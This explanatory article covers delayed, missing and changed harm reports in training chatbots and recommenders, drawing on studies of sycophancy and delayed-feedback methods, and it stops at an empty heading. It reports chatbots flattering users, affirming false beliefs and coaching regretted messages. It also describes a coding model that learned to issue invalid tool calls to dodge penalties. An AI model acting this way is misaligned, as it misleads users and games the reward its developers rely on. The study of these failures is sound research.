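# When harm reports arrive after the reward: late and contradictory feedback in training recommenders and chatbots

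## What does it mean for a harm report to arrive after the reward?

Recommender systems, which choose the products, posts and videos a person sees, and chatbots both learn partly from how users react. A click or thumbs-up reaches the company's logs within seconds or minutes, but a complaint, refund request or statement of regret may take days, and many never come. If the company trains its system in the meantime, the training data include the approval but not the later report of harm. Researchers in advertising, reinforcement learning and human-computer interaction have each studied parts of this problem, mostly calling it "delayed feedback".

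Suppose that on a Monday evening a woman asks a chatbot to help her reply to her brother after a quarrel about money. The chatbot drafts an angry message. She immediately asks for a harsher last line, gives the draft a thumbs-up and sends it to her brother. That night the company updates the model on the day's conversations. On Tuesday her brother stops taking her calls, and she regrets sending the message. The following Monday she fills in the company's complaint form.

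Her request for a harsher last line is *implicit feedback*, behaviour that the company takes as a sign of approval without having asked her. The thumbs-up is *explicit feedback*, a judgment she stated on purpose. The complaint is also explicit feedback, and it is a *harm report*, an explicit judgment that an interaction did damage. To train on these reactions, the company has to turn them into numbers. A *label* is the value it attaches to a logged example (1 for a good reply, say), and a *reward* is a score that the model is trained to increase. On Monday night, the company can base both only on the follow-up message and the thumbs-up, which make up the *early reward*. The label is *provisional* because a complaint could still overturn it, though it may look the same in the log as a final label.

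Cases like hers do occur. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran automated classifiers over 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. In one cluster of about 50 instances, people sent relatives, partners or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached, then expressed regret with phrases such as "it wasn't me". Across the whole sample, about 18 conversations in 100,000 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. That figure covers only people who said so in the same conversation, so it would not include the woman with the complaint form.

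### How the early reward gets into the model

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare replies, and the developer uses those judgments to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how people will judge a reply. The chatbot then generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's *policy* to make high-scoring replies more likely. A policy is the rule that decides which reply to give or, in a recommender, which item to show. As Sharma and colleagues note, developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications, but human judgments still play a central part.

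The reward model matters for the timeline because it carries the thumbs-up far beyond the conversation it came from. One rating shifts the reward model slightly towards angry drafts, and the reward model goes on to score a great many replies that no user ever rated. If the company deletes the woman's example a week later, the updates that already drew on it remain. (In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after training that drew on thumbs-up data had helped to make it excessively flattering.)

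Nightly updates are fast for a chatbot, but plausible. *Continuous training* means updating a deployed model on fresh user data as they come in. It has long been normal in advertising, where new campaigns and events change people's clicking habits from hour to hour. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) report in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that at Twitter, even a five-minute delay in updating a model could badly hurt its performance. Developers have started to train language models this way too. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor said it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its code-completion model and collect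 the next batch of data, which it called fast by the industry's standards.

A schedule like this works for Cursor because users usually react to a proposed edit within an hour. The company tracks whether the edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Both measures can reveal a bad edit early, but neither would catch a security flaw that surfaces two months later.

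The *observation window* is how long a training pipeline waits for feedback before it assigns a label. The woman's chatbot had a window of a few hours. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used far shorter windows in experiments on data from the Chinese shopping app Taobao. The pipeline waited about 15 minutes after a click to see whether a purchase followed, and another 15 after the purchase to see whether the buyer asked for a refund. Refunds counted for up to three days, so a refund on day two arrived long after the pipeline had first labelled the sale. Whether a report is late always depends on the window. A company that retrained its chatbot once a quarter would have received the woman's complaint before it retrained.

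### Late, missing and changed judgments

When a system is updated, its record of an interaction may show a follow-up message, a thumbs-up and no complaint. That record fits three situations: the harm report may be late, it may never come, or the user may not yet know the consequences that will change her judgment. A remedy that works in one of these situations can be useless in another.

A late report is a problem of timing. The company can wait longer for complaints before training, though the model will then be less up to date. It can train at once and add the example again with a corrected label when the complaint arrives. Or it can use past delays to estimate how many complaints are still to come, and reweight the training examples to match. If the complaints eventually arrive and can be matched to the right conversations, these methods could in principle remove the whole error.

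Delayed feedback makes early data misleading when the length of the delay depends on whether the outcome was good or bad, a pattern known as *reward-dependent delay*. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) isolates this effect in a test. An algorithm repeatedly picks one of four classifiers and learns only whether that classifier labeled a randomly drawn record correctly. In one condition, successes are reported at once and errors 128 rounds later. In a comparison condition, the same share of each classifier's results is late on average, but which ones are late is random. The early results there are a fair sample despite the delay, so a classifier that is right nine times in ten looks that accurate. When only the errors are late, as with the woman's chatbot, the early results are all successes, for good and bad classifiers alike.

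Now suppose she never fills in the form, so the thumbs-up stands. The *reporting rate* is the share of harmed users who ever file a report. The proportion of harmful conversations that carry a harm report when the window closes is the reporting rate multiplied by the share of reports that come in before the deadline. A longer window can raise the share that arrives in time, but not the reporting rate. Sharma and colleagues treat their estimates of realised harm as a probable lower bound because people may act on a chatbot's guidance, regret it and never return to say so.

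A company could help make up for missing reports by asking a random sample of users, some days later, how things turned out. This would also let it estimate the reporting rate. It can also look for other traces of harm, such as refunds or closed accounts. Giving extra weight to the complaints that do arrive is riskier, because it works only if the company knows how people who complain differ from those who stay silent.

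Cursor's model Composer is a small example of what can happen when training leaves out some negative feedback. Cursor at first discarded every training example in which the model had issued an invalid tool call, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was not penalized for those failures. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples, which it could do because its own logs recorded them. A company has much less information when a harmed user leaves without reporting the harm.

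A changed judgment is different because the early label was accurate when the user gave it. The woman did like the draft on Monday evening, and collecting a thousand more ratings then would only measure that opinion more precisely. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the fact that a rating given at the end of a chat is partly a forecast, since most of the value of advice lies in what happens after the user acts on it. The chatbot's reply has just helped to form the beliefs behind that forecast. If a shopping assistant wrongly tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, it raises both her expectations and her rating. Training on the rating then favours replies that produce optimistic forecasts, whether or not the purchase works out.

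Fixing this requires *hindsight feedback*, a judgment that a person makes after the consequences are known or have been simulated. A company can go back to the user after the event, or it can show evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate, as Liang and colleagues propose.

There is little direct evidence so far that people revise their ratings of chatbots. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot conversations immediately and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings. Trust changed in 40 of them, and 32 of those changes were downward. Ratings of harmfulness changed in only 15, every time towards more harm. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had emailed colleagues to assure them of a workplace policy, and one of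 them explained that it was no longer in force. The study is very small, and homework made up 69% of the conversations it captured. Of the five dimensions tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and that result would not survive a standard correction for testing five dimensions. The study shows that the second rating can differ from the first, but gives little idea of how often.

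Sharma and colleagues also found similar evidence in a much larger set of ratings, from more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when the transcript showed that users had already acted against their own values, often with open regret, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs, apparently without noticing. The ratings cover whole conversations, and people who rate them may not be typical users. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if users' ratings reflect harm only once they have recognised it.

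Unlike late or missing reports, changed judgments also raise the question of which judgment should count. Tuesday's regret might itself pass if the quarrel turns out to have eased tensions. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their participants revised their judgments because of better information, shifting expectations or hindsight bias. No statistical correction can settle which judgment should count, so a company that trains on the later one is choosing to serve the user's Tuesday view over their Monday view.

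The three problems often occur together. The woman in the example changed her mind on Tuesday and reported late. If she had kept her regret to herself, the report would have been missing instead of late. The problems can also occur alone. When someone finds a reply offensive as soon as she reads it and leaves without comment, the report is missing, but she has not changed her mind.

### The advertising problem runs the other way

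Most of the technical work on delayed feedback comes from advertising, where the late event is good news. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) describes the typical case, in which a click on an advert shows up within seconds but any sale takes hours or days. *Display advertising* (2017) gives a range of a few milliseconds to months for the delay between click and purchase. An advertiser trying to predict sales therefore sees many clicks that have not yet led to a sale.

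The simplest form of continuous training treats each example as a failure until proved otherwise. In the version that Ktena and colleagues describe, the pipeline immediately feeds every displayed advert to the model with a negative label, then feeds it in again with a positive label if the user clicks. Adverts that users will click later are "fake negatives" until then, and they make the model's early estimates too low. With harm reports, the pipeline instead counts a reply as good until somebody complains, so early estimates of its quality are too high.

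On paper, one problem is the other with the labels swapped. A model that the advertising researcher Olivier Chapelle published in 2014 makes this plain. Let p be the chance that a click ever leads to a purchase, and let the delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. The chance of having seen no purchase after time t is then

(1 − p) + p · exp(−λt)

The term (1 − p) is the probability that a person will never buy, and the rest of the expression is the probability that they will buy but haven't yet. Chapelle's method trains one model to predict whether a person will buy and another to predict how long the purchase will take, then discards the second after training. If p is instead the probability that a reply will eventually draw a complaint, the same expression gives the probability that it has drawn none by time t.

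The swap works less well when harm goes unreported. Shops have good reason to record sales, so a purchase will usually enter the data eventually, but harm enters only if the user reports it. In the swapped formula, users who were harmed but never reported it remain in the (1 − p) term permanently, along with users who were content. Advertising methods are therefore a natural starting point for handling late reports, but they help much less with missing ones. They help even less with changed judgments, because a purchase is a fact that nobody has to reconsider.

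In online shopping, late feedback can make an item look worse or better than it is. Luo and colleagues try to predict whether a click will lead to a purchase that the buyer keeps. They observe that an item looks worse than it is while purchases are outstanding, and better while refunds are outstanding. In their comparison, a model that predicted kept purchases directly overestimated the true number by about 24%, compared with 4% for a model that predicted purchases and refunds separately. Delay is probably not the only reason, because they attribute the overestimate to the direct model's inability to distinguish people who never bought from people who bought and returned the item.

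### Ordinary delayed reward has no misleading first signal

In reinforcement learning, a learning program called an agent takes actions in an environment, receives rewards and tries to maximise their sum. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two meanings of "delayed reward". A *sparse reward* comes only at the end because nobody can sensibly score the steps in between. For example, a chess program gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but no score for individual moves. With a *reward collection delay*, every step has its own score, but the agent receives it some steps later. Liotet thinks this delay usually slows learning without changing how well the agent performs in the end.

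In both cases the agent lacks information until the reward comes, whereas the chatbot has the wrong reward from the first minute. A closer analogy would be a chess program that trained on applause from spectators, who clap for every showy sacrifice, and received the results of its games a week later.

One difficulty with delayed rewards also applies to harm reports. When a delay is *anonymous*, in Liotet's term, the reward arrives without any indication of which step earned it, and the agent has to work out which step to credit. A complaint form that does not ask which conversation went wrong creates the same difficulty, because a complaint that nobody can match to a reply cannot be used to correct that reply's label. A late chess result is the only reward for the game, so the learner has what it needs once the result arrives. But even if the woman's complaint is perfectly matched to the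 reply, her thumbs-up is still in the log, and the next round of training will count both unless the pipeline has a rule for how a complaint affects an earlier rating.

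## When do people find out that they were harmed, and do they say so?

Online shops have good records of late negative feedback because each refund has a timestamp and is linked to a purchase. The Taobao data that Luo and colleagues released cover 41 million clicks on adverts, 3.7 million purchases and 2 million refunds. The ratio of refunds to purchases isn't typical of ordinary shopping, because the researchers deliberately oversampled active users with high refund rates. Most refunds came soon after the purchase, while purchases followed clicks more slowly and with more varied delays. Consistent with this, waiting up to about 72 minutes after a click for a purchase improved the researchers' predictions, but waiting more than about 15 minutes for a refund made them worse.

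Many of the fastest refund requests probably come from second thoughts about the order, so they are poor evidence of how quickly people discover a fault. Someone who asks for her money back ten minutes after ordering a coat has not worn it yet. She may have picked the wrong size or seen the same coat cheaper elsewhere.

The way Luo and colleagues built the dataset also makes refunds look faster than they are. They oversampled users with high refund rates, who asked for their money back sooner than others, and this shifts the whole curve earlier. They tentatively attribute these users' speed to immediate dissatisfaction or automated return policies. The dataset also counts later events for at most 15 days, so it misses a refund for a kettle that fails after two months. The researchers acknowledge that refunds can come weeks after a purchase.

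Chatbot companies have no record as clear as product returns, because users can't return bad advice. The delays that researchers have observed depend on how they looked for regret. Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations, so they could only find regret that came quickly, as in "I regretted it instantly". Gebreegziabher's participants gave their second rating when a related email arrived, so the delay depended on the timing of the email. Neither method could detect the regret of someone who realises a year later that she should not have left her job. Sharma and colleagues compare such cases to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship and only recognise it years afterwards.

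### Harm that never becomes a complaint

A harmed user complains only if she notices the harm, connects it with the system and thinks a report is worth her time. Many people may never notice. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 48 of every 100,000 conversations, more than twice the rate for users acting against their own values. In one cluster of about 50 instances, people came to believe in conspiracies and other distorted accounts of reality, such as coordinated surveillance by intelligence agencies, after Claude had agreed with them. Some then cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and the consequences included lost money and legal trouble. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, writing things like "you've opened my eyes". In a training log, that message would look like strong approval,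 and the user won't report harm while the belief lasts.

Users can catch a chatbot flattering them when they have something to check it against. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user tested the chatbot with business ideas they knew were weak, and it still supported the ideas. Others compared its answers with other chatbots, web searches or books, or noticed that it contradicted itself when they rephrased a question. People who turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask would struggle to run these checks.

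The Reddit users complained, but to each other. A developer that trains on feedback from its own buttons and forms would not see those posts, and could rarely match one to the conversation that prompted it. Several of the complaints are about other people. One user describes people drifting away from friends who try to help them, because ChatGPT keeps telling them that they are right to do so. These people would presumably give ChatGPT a good rating. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about flattery, but they searched for posts by keyword and counted with word lists, so the figure cannot be used as a reporting rate.

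Interviews with people who use AI to help with personal messages, published in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), suggest that a company would sometimes be wrong to infer missing complaints from users drifting away. Participants who found AI helpful in their relationships tended to use it less over time, possibly because the help had worked. About half of the participants said that it had little or no effect on their relationships, yet most of them still wanted to use it, partly because it helped with conversations in the moment. The interviews cannot establish how common either pattern is.

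### Ratings of 500,000 Claude conversations

To compare early approval with later regret on a large scale, researchers need both ratings and some sign of what happened next. Sharma and colleagues had some of both. They studied how often a conversation could leave people worse off by their own standards. A chatbot might distort what a user believes, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over decisions and actions that ought to express the user's own values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone values or does next, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion.

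A small Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human grader's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe grades, at 76 in 100,000 conversations.

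The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up around 40% of the traffic, so a company that watched only its average rating could miss problems in the riskier subjects.

The higher-than-average share of thumbs-up for risky conversations comes from a separate sample of conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The pattern held for each of the three dangers, at moderate or severe levels, and was consistent across subject areas.

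This does not prove that users prefer the risky replies, because the comparison is between different conversations and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. People who come looking for validation may be more likely to give praise. A user who gave a whole conversation a thumbs-up may have liked something other than the doubtful advice. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during 2025, but that may reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may leave feedback about those mistakes, which would make other kinds of conversation look more common.

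When the harm seemed to have already happened, users who had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that were not really theirs gave below-average ratings, while users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ones. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to whether users were aware of the harm.

That explanation is plausible, but the split is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the researchers identified the two groups differently. They identified cases involving actions and value judgments mainly by signs of regret and resentment. A user who sent a cruel message and remained pleased with it would often not have been counted, so we would expect low ratings among the cases they found. A false belief counted if the user had accepted it or acted on it, even without regret. The result for value judgments also comes only from the rated sample, since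 the researchers found no such case in the 1.5 million unrated conversations.

The high ratings for false beliefs are therefore the more informative finding. The classifier had found signs that users were misled in those conversations, yet on average they gave higher ratings than usual. A later harm report could correct the rating only if something outside the conversation changed the user's mind.

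Sharma and colleagues also checked for the same bias in a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad behaviour, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. The share of selected replies that encouraged users to hand over their judgment barely changed as the sets grew. So the reward model did not strongly favour such replies, as raw thumbs-up data might suggest it would, but it did not select against them either. The prompts were artificial, and they found that the model grading the replies was inconsistent.

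### Experiments with flattering advice

The Claude ratings don't show whether the chatbot's flattery itself raises ratings, but experiments can. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first showed that *sycophancy*, the field's word for excessive agreement or flattery, is common. When they gave 11 leading models Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

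In two of the experiments, participants imagined facing a dilemma from such a post and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers assigned the flattering or disapproving version at random, so differences in participants' answers should be due to the chatbot rather than to the sort of person who seeks flattery.

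Participants in all three experiments rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Those who read flattering replies were also more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined dilemmas, and 10% lower when people discussed their own conflicts. After the imagined dilemmas, participants wrote a message to the other person. Three quarters of those who read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who read a flattering one.

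In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. They also often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who mistake agreement for an impartial verdict have no reason to go back and change their ratings.

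Cheng and colleagues measured everything in a single session, so their results concern what people intended to do next. They did not find out whether anyone's quarrel got worse, or whether anyone later wished they had apologised. Their results are consistent with the idea that flattery suppresses complaints about the harm it causes, but the experiments did not test it. For example, a user who leaves the chat surer that she was right might blame her brother, and not the chatbot, when he stops answering.

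There is also some evidence against it. The comparison chatbot in the study by Cheng and colleagues actively disapproved of what people had done, and criticism may make people more contrite than they would have been without any advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, in a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts. After one conversation, the flattered participants blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. The two studies did not measure quite the same outcomes. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read a neutral reply as approval, which would make neutral and flattering chatbots hard to tell apart. But some of the gap they found may come from the benefits of being challenged.

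### Trials that lasted for weeks

People act on chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Researchers have to stay in touch with these people to learn whether they were glad they followed it.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 UK adults for four weeks. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made five versions of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adjusting its internal activity to change how strongly it tried to befriend the user. The friendliest version expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and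 distant.

After the first conversation, people rated the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided one. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than at first and the others more so. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will approve of this behaviour in the long run.

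That is a real change of judgment, but the later ratings did not reverse the early ones. A developer that trained only on ratings from the twentieth session would still pick a friendly version, though by a smaller margin. Helpfulness ratings would not have helped it choose, because the friendly and colder versions scored about the same throughout.

The friendly versions of the chatbot made people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants grew more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. A company that counts return visits as implicit approval would see these users as satisfied.

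The trial produced little evidence of outright damage. After four weeks, users of the friendly and colder versions did not differ in emotional or social health. People who had talked about emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate study, whose participants had talked to a chatbot only once, suggests that the politics group had improved while the emotional group had stayed the same, though people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. If so, the emotional group missed an improvement, and people are unlikely to complain about that because they don't know they could have improved.

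Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar problem in a three-week trial with 1,364 adults in the US. Participants who used a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do some harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those with the flattering version consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They also felt more understood, and that feeling grew over the three weeks.

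By this measure, the early approval was right, since participants had not changed their minds after three weeks. But people with the flattering chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social contacts than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their general mood was no different. The researchers attribute part of the effect to participants comparing their friends and family with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as understood. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

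If the effect is real, no participant could have reported it. Someone whose satisfaction was 5.5 couldn't know that it would have been 5.7 with a different chatbot. Researchers can detect the loss only by comparing randomly assigned groups. A company could observe its users for a year and then survey all of them, and they would still say the chatbot had been helpful. To detect this kind of harm, the company would have to give different users different versions and ask about their lives as well as the product.

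Letting people try the alternatives before they choose doesn't help much either. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering version. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than those who picked another version to say it gave the most useful advice.

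### Is the later judgment the better one?

Regret doesn't always show that an earlier thumbs-up was a mistake. The person knows more by the time she regrets it, but some of what she has learned is whether she was lucky.

Suppose the chatbot instead talks the woman out of the angry message and drafts a fair and friendly one. Her brother, who lost his job that morning, takes it badly and stops answering anyway. She regrets sending it just as much, although nobody could have given her better advice on Monday. Psychologists call judging a decision by its result *outcome bias*. If she complains and the company trains on her complaint, it penalises a good reply.

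Bad luck would matter less if the company compared many similar cases, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out. That works only if the company hears about both. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether to raise an old grievance with a relative. It tells half of them to raise it. Things improve in 300 of those 500 families and get worse in 50, and 10 people complain. It tells the other half to leave the matter alone, nothing changes, and nobody complains. If the company counted only complaints, it would conclude that leaving the matter alone was the better advice. A survey of a random sample of users would give a very different answer, because it would also reach people whose families improved.

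A user can also correctly report that things went badly but be mistaken about the cause. The woman and her brother were already quarrelling about money, and she had asked for a harsher last line. Sharma and colleagues found that people whose conversations carried these risks had usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. To train the chatbot, the company needs to know whether a different reply would have led to a better result, rather than who was to blame. One person's regret is weak evidence that another reply would have helped. Random assignment, as in the trials above, gives much stronger evidence, but only about the average effect across a group, not about whether the chatbot caused any one user's quarrel.

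Refunds raise the same difficulty in a milder form, because a refund does not always mean that the recommendation was bad. A buyer may return a good coat because returns are free, and some people habitually return things whatever the shop recommends. Luo and colleagues treat a kept purchase as a better sign of satisfaction than a purchase alone, which is reasonable on average.

Sometimes a person's first judgment should still count after they change their mind. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often deliberately sought affirming replies for emotional support. They argue that removing flattery entirely may be misguided. If a chatbot's replies made someone feel less alone on a terrible evening, she benefited, even if she later decides that the replies were only flattery. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings they found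 could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Deferring can be the right choice, since most patients are better off trusting a competent doctor than working out their own treatment.

The hardest cases are those in which the user never changes her mind. If she still believes a false story, asking her again later will only produce the same approval. Someone else has to decide whether she was misled, and outsiders make mistakes too. Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model make this judgment from the transcript alone. The beliefs at risk of distortion were most often about what another person thought or felt, for instance that a partner "is clearly a narcissist". Neither Claude nor the researchers could check what the partner was like, so some of the beliefs they counted as distorted may have been true.

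Cheng and colleagues also relied on outsiders, Reddit users who voted on who had behaved badly. They acknowledge that the votes may reflect the norms of one community, although their results held up when they used other judges. The voters did consider the other person in the dispute, whom user feedback leaves out. The woman's brother never used the chatbot, so he could not rate it on Monday or fill in a form a week later.

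## What does a model learn if it is trained before the reports arrive?

A model trained before users' reports arrive will overrate harmful replies, even if the company has already decided what counts as harm and how much it matters. A short calculation shows by how much.

Let h be the chance that a reply harms the user, and c the cost of one harm, in the same units as the early reward. Let r be the reporting rate, and F(w) the share of eventual reports that arrive within an observation window of length w. Only a share r · F(w) of harms reaches the training data in time, so the data show a harm rate of h · r · F(w) instead of h. If the company treats every user who has not complained as unharmed, then

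true value = early reward − c · h

learned value = early reward − c · h · r · F(w)

The model therefore overrates the reply by c · h · (1 − r · F(w)). The error is zero for a harmless reply and grows with the chance of harm. (This assumes that nobody complains falsely, that the company can match each report to the right reply, and that it has enough data to estimate the averages exactly.)

### A plain reply and a flattering one

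Suppose the chatbot has two possible replies to people like the woman with the angry brother. The plain reply, A, keeps the user chatting 60% of the time and harms 1% of users. The flattering reply, B, keeps the user chatting 70% of the time and harms 5%. The company gives 1 point for a continued chat and subtracts c = 5 points for a harm. With harms counted, A is worth 0.60 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.55 and B is worth 0.70 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.45, so the company should prefer A.

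Now suppose that every harmed user eventually complains, but only 20% of the complaints have arrived when training starts. A appears to be worth 0.59 and B 0.65, so training favours B. The result depends on how much of the harm is in the data:

| Share of harms in the data, r · F(w) | Learned value of A | Learned value of B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.65 | B |
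| 40% | 0.58 | 0.60 | B |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.575 | Tie |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.50 | A |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |

B leads by 0.10 in early reward, but its extra harm carries a penalty of 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. The ranking is wrong whenever the visible part of that penalty is less than 0.10, which happens when r · F(w) is below 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5.

The age of the training data therefore matters. Suppose the company updates its labels with every complaint received so far, and complaint delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of one week. A training set that covers the past month evenly would include about 77% of the harms, enough to rank A first, but one that covers only the past week would include about 37%, and B would rank first.

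Waiting can't help if too few harmed users ever complain. If the reporting rate is 40%, the values settle at 0.58 and 0.60, and B stays ahead however long the company waits. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports a similar contrast in tests of how to measure a classifier's recall, the share of true cases it catches, on a data stream. At the end of the stream, a simple uncorrected estimate was off by less than 0.01 when every label eventually arrived, but by 0.43 when some never did.

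The threshold also depends on c. If each harm subtracted 10 points instead of 5, the company would need only a quarter of the harms in its data to rank the replies correctly. If each subtracted less than 2.5, B really would be the better reply. Early data are therefore most likely to put the replies in the wrong order when the extra harm only slightly outweighs the extra appeal. Very serious harms can affect the ranking even when most reports are missing, if the company gives them enough weight.

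The order can flip only if the reply that appeals more at first also does more harm, and often it doesn't. Luo and colleagues found that the more often people bought a Taobao item after clicking on it, the lower its refund rate generally was, so early sales were usually a good sign. The exception was the group with the highest purchase rates, above 80%, where refund rates rose again. That is one group in one dataset, but a system that looks for the highest purchase rates will pick from that group first.

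### Equal delays do not cancel out

The two replies in the example have the same reporting rate and the same delays, but the error doesn't cancel when the company compares them. B causes more harm than A, so the same missing share leaves out more harm for B. With 80% of the harms missing, the model overrates A by 0.04 and B by 0.20.

The problem arises because the data contains all of the continued chats but only 20% of the harms. If it also contained only 20% of the continued chats, both values would shrink to a fifth, to 0.11 and 0.09, and A would still have the higher value.

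Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, study a simpler case. A program repeatedly chooses between actions and averages the rewards it has seen from each. Each choice produces a single reward, which may arrive late or never. If failures arrive later than successes, the average is too high for every action. But if each reward is either a success or a failure, and the delays follow the same pattern for every action, the better action still has the higher average.

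The ranking of actions can change when their delays differ. Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time, but half of its successes arrive late. The early data contain 30 successes for every 40 failures, a success rate of 43%. Another action succeeds 50% of the time, but half of its failures arrive late, so its early success rate is 67%. Lancewicki and colleagues point out that the bias can run in opposite directions for different actions and make the best one look worse than the others. A chatbot could face this problem too if the benefits of honest advice and the harms of flattery both take weeks to appear.

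### More data makes the wrong answer more certain

With little data, the company might still choose A by luck. Suppose the data include 20% of harms, and users who report harm are neither more nor less likely to have continued the chat. With 100 conversations for each reply, A would come out ahead about one time in four. With 1,000 each, that would happen less than 2% of the time, and with 10,000 almost never. More data reduces the random error but not the bias.

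Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first Covid-19 vaccination. One survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. At one stage, it was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been. Another survey, which used a panel of about 1,000 people recruited by post from a list of home addresses, was off by about 4 points.

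*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) explains why a larger sample doesn't help. When people's willingness to respond is correlated with their answers, and the survey reaches a fixed share of the population, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. With a hundred times as many responses, the same error is ten times as large relative to the stated uncertainty.

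Comparisons between groups were also unreliable. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of US states by vaccine uptake correlated only weakly with the official ranking, at 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement. By May the correlation had improved to 0.78. A company takes a similar risk if it trusts its logs to rank replies but not to measure their exact value.

A small random survey could do better than the logs. If the company asked 500 randomly chosen recipients of each reply how things turned out, and they all answered accurately, it would rank A first about 95% of the time. In practice some people wouldn't answer, which would bring back part of the bias.

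### Slow harms disappear most

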